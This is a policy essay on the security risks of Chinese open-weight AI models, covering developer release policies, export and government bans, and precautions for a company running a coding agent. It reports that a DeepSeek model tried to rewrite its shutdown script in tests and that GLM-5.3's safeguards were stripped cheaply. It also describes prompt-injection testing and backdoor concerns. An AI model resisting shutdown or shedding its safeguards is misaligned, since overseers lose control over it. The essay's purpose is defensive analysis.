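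For now, the risk depends mainly on what the model is used for. A false answer about Tiananmen Square doesn't let anyone into a company's network, and a shop that uses Qwen to sort returns has little reason to care about it. A foreign ministry that uses the same model to summarise reports on Taiwan has a security problem. Banks are somewhere in between. Cyril Gorlla, CTGT's founder, says that financial firms worry about how a censored model would describe the risks in China's property market. A bank could check this by asking the model the same questions about China's property market and another country's, as CTGT did with its pairs of prompts.

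## Choosing a response: withholding, restricting, banning or self-hosting

Developers, governments and customers can each act on some of the risks, but an action that removes one risk may leave others unchanged or make them worse. For example, a bank that finds that a model's account of Chinese property is slanted can switch to another model. This protects the bank's analysis, but doesn't stop a thief from using the first model to break into the bank's systems.

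In the table, "hidden behaviour" covers backdoors, political triggers and slanted answers.

| Response | Data | Misuse by others | Hijacking | Hidden behaviour | Dependence on the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer keeps the weights private | All users must send data to a hosted service | Developer can filter requests and close accounts | No change | Harder for outsiders to inspect | Rises |
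| Developer delays the weights | No change | Gives defenders time | No change | Allows time for outside tests | No change |
| Developer reduces attack ability | No change | Falls until somebody retrains the model | A hijacked agent may do less damage | No change | No change |
| China bans exports of attack-capable models | No change | Fewer new models for attackers abroad | No change | No change | Foreign customers may lose access |
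| Government bans a model from its own systems | Protects official data | No change | Depends on the replacement | Removes that model's | Falls within government |
| Labels and published tests | Help customers choose a safer service | No change | Show buyers which models are weak | Show where a model is in use | Make replacement easier |
| Customer retrains the model | No change | No change | Falls if the training targets it | Removes some censorship, perhaps not a backdoor | No change |
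| Customer runs the weights itself | Developer receives nothing | No change | No change | No change | Old version stays available, new ones may not |

### What the developers have done

Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks in August 2026, saying it would use the time to test and strengthen its safeguards. According to Axios, it gave selected security partners early access in controlled environments and offered to have a GLM model scan open-source projects for bugs. Z.ai claimed its models had found 2,400 flaws, of which more than 1,000 were critical or high in severity and some were in the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers.

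The delay helped defenders whose software Z.ai had already scanned, if they could write and install a patch within two weeks. It helped less with the safeguards, since Anthropic removed most of them from the released model for about $4,400. Z.ai acknowledged at launch that it couldn't control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public.

Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the attack abilities of Hy4 before releasing it in November, and that Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Developers can reduce these abilities by leaving material about attacks out of the training data. Fangcun's Li Xiaojian calls this a good balance between cost and effectiveness, but not a complete solution.

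This approach should be harder to undo than refusals, because removing a refusal only exposes what the model already knows, while a skill it never learned has to be trained into it. That training costs more but is possible. Z.ai turned GLM-5.2 into the much more dangerous GLM-5.3 by further training the same base model, and a well-funded group could presumably try something similar with Hy4.

Ding and Anderson also report that the new models are better at defence, which is surprising because attack and defence need most of the same skills. Ding and Anderson give no scores for Hy4 or K3.1 Pro from before and after the change. Running ExploitBench and a patch-writing test on each model and its predecessor would show whether the developers have separated attack ability from defence ability.

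Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights, so people can use the full version only through a hosted service. Alibaba has an obvious commercial reason to sell access to its best model rather than give it away, though it may have withheld the weights for safety. It had also withheld the weights of Qwen3-Max in 2025, before China proposed any export ban.

Outsiders have checked some of these models. Tencent had Fangcun and the Israeli-American start-up Alice review Hy4's risks, and Z.ai worked with Concordia AI in September, according to Metro Libre's *DeepSeek encarga a una consultora externa una evaluación*. DeepSeek paid Concordia AI to assess V4-Pro and promised not to review, change or block the results. Concordia AI found that the August version was substantially safer than the April preview and had limited ability to copy itself or deceive people. It also found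 that the model sometimes resisted being shut down.

DeepSeek's promise makes the assessment more credible, although a company paid for one assessment may still want to be hired for another. The unwelcome result about shutdown suggests that Concordia AI didn't simply write what its client wanted. Its researchers also warned that skilled attackers could get around the safety improvements by altering the weights.

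### DeepSeek's rules for releasing weights

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risks, covered most fully in English by ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The company will decide separately whether to host a model and whether to publish its weights, so it could approve a model for hosting without approving the release of its weights. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) notes that DeepSeek has not closed any particular model.

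DeepSeek will assess each new model in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. In each area, it will assign one of three levels by comparing the model with its rivals.

| Level | Ability in the area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, below the leading closed ones | Analysis against red lines, measures to reduce the risk, and approval by an ethics committee |
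| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | As for L2, plus a documented safety margin below the red line |

A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek treats as unacceptable, and the safety margin is the gap between that line and the risk that remains after precautions. If the remaining risk is too high, DeepSeek can delay the release, release another version instead or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026).

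The levels depend on what other companies have released, which creates a loophole. Suppose the strongest open-weight model scores 50 on a cyber test and the best closed model scores 80. A new DeepSeek model that scores 60 is L2 and needs the committee's approval. If Z.ai publishes a model that scores 65 the week before, the same DeepSeek model drops to L1 and no longer needs it. That makes some sense for added risk, since attackers could use Z.ai's model anyway, but it would also let the companies raise the total danger in turns. (The scores are invented.)

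*Beyond the binary*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, also proposes tiers for open-weight release, but bases them on demonstrated safety and the context of use. DeepSeek's red lines could be used to set such tiers if they stayed fixed while the rivals improved. But DeepSeek says it bases the red lines mainly on expert judgement, according to the Bulgarian site Actualno, and it sets no numerical limits. It also hasn't promised to publish the full analysis behind a safety margin, so outsiders may have to trust DeepSeek that a margin exists.

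DeepSeek will test every candidate for release without the filters that surround its hosted service. This is better than testing only the chatbot, because the filters don't come with the weights. But the published accounts don't mention DeepSeek testing a copy with its trained-in refusals removed, which is what a determined criminal would use. OpenAI did something similar in 2025. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss that August, it trained copies to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cyber attack, and tested those. It had delayed the release because weights "can't be pulled back", as its chief executive Sam Altman put it in Silicon UK's *OpenAI Delays Open Source Model Indefinitely*.

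DeepSeek also distinguishes a model that can deceive people from one that tends to do so, according to *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026). The distinction is useful for loss of control, where the model's own tendencies cause the harm, but it provides little reassurance about misuse, because the person misusing the model can retrain it to change those tendencies.

The ethics committee has at least seven members from teams including management, security, legal and product, and it may invite outside experts, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026). DeepSeek says the teams that test models must be independent of those that release them, but the committee is still part of the company. 刘 doubts whether voluntary promises like these will hold when they conflict with commercial interests. It will be easy to check whether future model cards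 state which risks DeepSeek evaluated and why it decided to publish, as the company has promised.

Until now DeepSeek had disclosed much less. The South China Morning Post (2025) learned only from an unnamed source that the company had tested its models for dangers such as self-replication. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI systems, lists twelve companies with published safety policies. None is Chinese, although Zhipu had signed an international pledge in May 2024 to write one. DeepSeek's policy fills part of that gap, but the company can't use it to withdraw V4-Pro and V4.1-Flash, which are already public.

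### Export and safety rules in China

In October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed banning the export of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks, or threaten military targets. The draft could also limit the overseas deployment of language models that officials consider "world-leading".

Mark Witzke, who studies US-China technology policy at the University of California San Diego, had already told Shen (2026) in July that Beijing might decide, as Washington had with Mythos, that such models were too dangerous to release, especially with open weights. TeamT5's Charles Li suggests a second motive, as he thinks Beijing increasingly sees these abilities as strategic assets.

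The motive would help predict what the ban covers. A government worried about criminals would also restrict dangerous models at home, while one protecting an asset might keep them available to its own agencies. Either way, foreign attackers would find fewer new Chinese models to download, but so would hospitals and software companies abroad. The draft would also confirm one of the House chairmen's fears, that Beijing will cut off foreign customers once they depend on its models.

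China also issued a third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September, through the standards committee TC260. Earlier versions were voluntary guidance for companies. According to Actualno, the new version is the first to warn that the most powerful models may get around their safeguards and resist being shut down. Actualno calls DeepSeek's policy a direct result of this change in official thinking. The timing is consistent with that, but DeepSeek had other reasons to act in December, including the Korean thefts, CrowdStrike's reports and the draft export ban.

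### Bans and proposals outside China

Governments began restricting DeepSeek within weeks of R1's release. *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists early limits in Italy, Taiwan, Australia and South Korea, and at NASA and the US Navy. Most applied to the app on official devices, where the data risk is greatest. Such a ban stops an official from pasting a memo into DeepSeek's app on a work phone, but it doesn't cover a contractor's product built on Qwen under another name.

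In the United States, a Department of Homeland Security order keeps DeepSeek's technology out of federal civilian agencies' systems, according to Yeni Şafak. In June 2025, members of both parties proposed a wider law, the No Adversarial AI Act, which would have kept Chinese AI systems out of federal agencies generally, as reported in The Independent's *Bipartisan bill seeks to ban Chinese AI from federal agencies* (2025).

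The House committees asked for much the same in November 2026, which suggests that no general ban had become law by then. Under their report's 12 recommendations, the government would bar Chinese models from federal systems and federal contract work, extend existing restrictions beyond DeepSeek, and prohibit spending federal cybersecurity grants on Chinese models. Operators of critical infrastructure would remove the models from sensitive functions. The committees also recommended building an American alternative, finding out which models companies run, and sharing information about threats.

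The committees did not propose banning ordinary companies from using Chinese models. In a July letter to DoorDash, published by the House Homeland Security Committee, the chairmen recognised that companies choose these models for their price and flexibility, and asked for "appropriately tailored safeguards in sensitive and high-risk applications". Under the recommendations as reported, Airbnb could keep using Qwen to answer customers, but a contractor writing software for the Navy would have to use a different model.

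Congress has also considered punishing the developers. A bill from April 2026 would have the government consider sanctions on Chinese companies that copy American models without permission, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. A House China committee report urged Congress to have the Commerce Department evaluate DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax for the Entity List. Listing them would do little to protect the models' users. Z.ai was already on the list when it released GLM-5.3, and Americans could still download the model, though the export limits that come with listing may slow Z.ai's next one.

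Axios reported in August that the Trump administration appeared to be considering rules for open models in general. Such rules could cover gpt-oss as well as GLM, so they would address the risk from open weights regardless of a model's country of origin. A ban on Chinese models would leave that risk in place for models from other countries.

### For and against a ban

John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House China committee, argued in 2025 that "hostile AI systems have no business operating inside our government". He and his fellow chairman Andrew Garbarino now cite the history of Huawei and ZTE as support. A congressional committee warned about the two companies' telecoms equipment in 2012, but small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove it. On this argument, waiting for proof costs more than acting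 early, because the product is already in wide use by the time the proof arrives.

The comparison is partly right. The House Homeland Security Committee is correct that renamed models are harder to trace than equipment, and a company can't replace a model it doesn't know it has. But a company that knows which model it uses can usually replace it more easily than a carrier can replace its radio masts, particularly if it accesses the model through a standard API.

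A government can also justify a ban without evidence of a backdoor. Let *d* be the extra yearly chance of a serious compromise with the Chinese model, *L* the loss if it happens and *C* the yearly cost of using something else. The ban is worthwhile if

*d* × *L* > *C*

In one hypothetical case, a ministry would pay $200,000 a year more for an American model, and a compromise would cost it $500 million. Banning Chinese models is worth the extra cost if *d* is above 0.04%, or one in 2,500. In another, a shop saves $20,000 a year by using a Chinese model for a task where the worst failure costs $100,000, so a ban would be worthwhile only if *d* were above 20%. No one can show that a Chinese model's *d* is below the ministry's threshold, but nothing found so far suggests a *d* close to the shop's.

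Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute thinks that retraining Chinese models to remove censorship and labelling products built on them would handle the risk without a ban (Drecksler, 2026, *No security backdoor has been publicly documented*). Perplexity's work on R1 supports his view that retraining can remove censorship, but *Sleeper Agents* counts against relying on it to remove a backdoor. The labels may be more valuable than the retraining, because they would fix the tracing problem that the chairmen describe.

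Hussein Abbass, who teaches AI at the University of New South Wales in Canberra, suggests that each country classify models for appropriate use, as it does films. This could work for products in shops and for government purchasing, where somebody checks the rating, but not for files that people download at home, where nobody does.

Uren likes the committees' proposal for an American open-weight alternative best, because companies will otherwise keep choosing Chinese models. An alternative would reduce dependence on Chinese suppliers and concerns about where the models come from, but criminals could get its weights just as easily. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt and Nong, 2025) advises policymakers to base their actions on a detailed understanding of how people actually use the models. That is a reason to find out which models companies run before deciding which uses to forbid.

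A broad ban could also hurt defenders. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face investigated with GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, because safeguards kept the leading American models from helping. A ban on all use of Chinese models would have taken that tool away from Hugging Face without restricting the intruders.

The evidence supports a ban where the data are secret or a failure could endanger many people, and disclosure and testing elsewhere. Banning a shop from using a low-cost Chinese model to sort returns would cost the shop's owner money and protect very little.

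### A company that wants a cheap coding agent

A software company might want DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash to write and repair code, using two billion input tokens and 200 million output tokens a month. This would cost $840 at DeepSeek's peak prices. It would cost $9,000 at the prices of Kimi K3, which are close to those of a mid-range Western model, if both models needed the same number of tokens. The company could therefore save about $8,000 a month, which is less than the cost of one experienced engineer in many American cities. If the precautions needed an extra full-time engineer, they could cost more than the company saved. Most of them are worth having with any coding agent, however, so the company should count only the extra work that this model causes.

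**Hosting.** To keep its source code away from DeepSeek, the company should avoid DeepSeek's API and either run the model on its own machines or use a host whose contract says it runs the weights itself. If the company downloads the model, it can follow DoorDash in checking the files' hashes and allowing only file formats that can't contain executable code. It should also keep a copy of the exact version it tests.

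A company that self-hosts a DeepSeek model to protect its data gives up the provider's guardrails, which raises the risk that the model will interfere with its own shutdown. In Concordia AI's evaluation, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its shutdown script in 40% of tests without those guardrails and 12% with them, according to ChinaTechNews. The company can add its own filters, but until it has tested them, it should plan for the 40% rate.

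**Permissions.** The agent can work on a copy of the code inside an isolated machine. It shouldn't have customers' data, passwords for live systems or permission to put its changes into the product. The machine should be able to connect only to the addresses the work requires, so that a hijacked agent can't send the code to an outsider. The software that monitors the agent and shuts it down has to run on a separate system, where the agent can't edit it. These limits work whether the agent misbehaves by accident, because of a planted instruction or because of a backdoor.

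**Code review.** The quality of the review can matter as much as the choice of model. Suppose the agent writes 1,000 changes a month and 20 of them contain a serious flaw. An automatic scanner that catches 60% of the flaws leaves eight, and a human reviewer who catches half of those leaves four. With a model that produced half as many flaws, four would also remain if the company used only the scanner. These figures are invented, and real reviewers may miss the same flaws as the scanner.

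CrowdStrike's results with R1 suggest another easy precaution, which is to keep customers' names, locations and politics out of the prompts. The company can also restrict the agent to a list of approved software packages, so that a package with a misspelt name won't install. Reviewers should check logins and access rights most carefully, because those failed in the site R1 built for a Uyghur community.

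**Hijacking tests.** The company needs its own tests of V4.1-Flash, because NIST's twelvefold figure is for R1-0528 and the clean record against public attacks is for GLM-5.2. It can plant instructions where its own agent will read them, such as in bug reports, code comments and the documentation of outside packages. It can also plant fake passwords, since any attempt to send one out is easy to detect. The testers should run the same attacks against an American model in the same set-up, and adapt any attacks that fail.

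The company would need about 300 tries without a successful attack to conclude that those attacks succeed less than roughly 1% of the time. If each try uses 50,000 input tokens and 5,000 output tokens, all 300 would cost about $3 at V4.1-Flash's off-peak price. The main expense is the staff time needed to invent good attacks.

**New versions.** A company that runs the model on its own server decides when the model changes, but one that uses a host should ask for a fixed version and advance notice of changes. The company should repeat all its tests before each switch, keeping the old attacks and adding new ones. Concordia AI's comparison of the April and August versions of V4-Pro suggests that an update can improve safety. The Straits Times reported that Fangcun's October tests of V4.1-Flash also found improvements, though the model still sometimes disobeyed. Better results might justify giving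 the agent more access, but the company should keep monitoring it.

After all this, the company still faces some risks. A backdoor with a rare trigger could get through the tests, and a small flaw in the code could get past the reviewers. An attacker may invent instructions that the testers didn't think of. DeepSeek could also decide under its new policy not to publish the next model's weights, which would leave the company with an ageing version or a hosted service. The House recommendations would stop the company using the model on any federal contracts. The company should therefore build its tools so that it can change models within a few days, and try switching once before it has to.

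### Weights that strangers already have

None of these precautions protects the company from an attacker who uses the model. The Korean banks' customers lost their data because a thief used DeepSeek. It made no difference whether the banks used it themselves, and a government ban on using the model on official devices would not have stopped the thief either. The House chairmen cite the thefts in a report that recommends such a ban, but the thefts instead support the report's recommendations on sharing threat information and strengthening defences.

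A company can reduce this risk only by defending its own systems. It can install patches faster, take systems off the internet if they don't need to be on it, and use the same low-cost models to look for flaws. It needs these defenses even if it buys all its AI from US companies.

Developers and governments can still affect the next model, but one cautious developer achieves little alone. Suppose five developers reach a dangerous level of ability at about the same time and each has an 80% chance of withholding its weights. If they decide independently, the chance that all five do so is

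0.8⁵ ≈ 33%

so the weights of at least one such model would probably become public. (The 80% is invented.) A rule that bound all five would do more than any company's policy. China's export ban might come close to one for Chinese developers, if it covers published weights, but it would not bind an American or French company that reached the same level.
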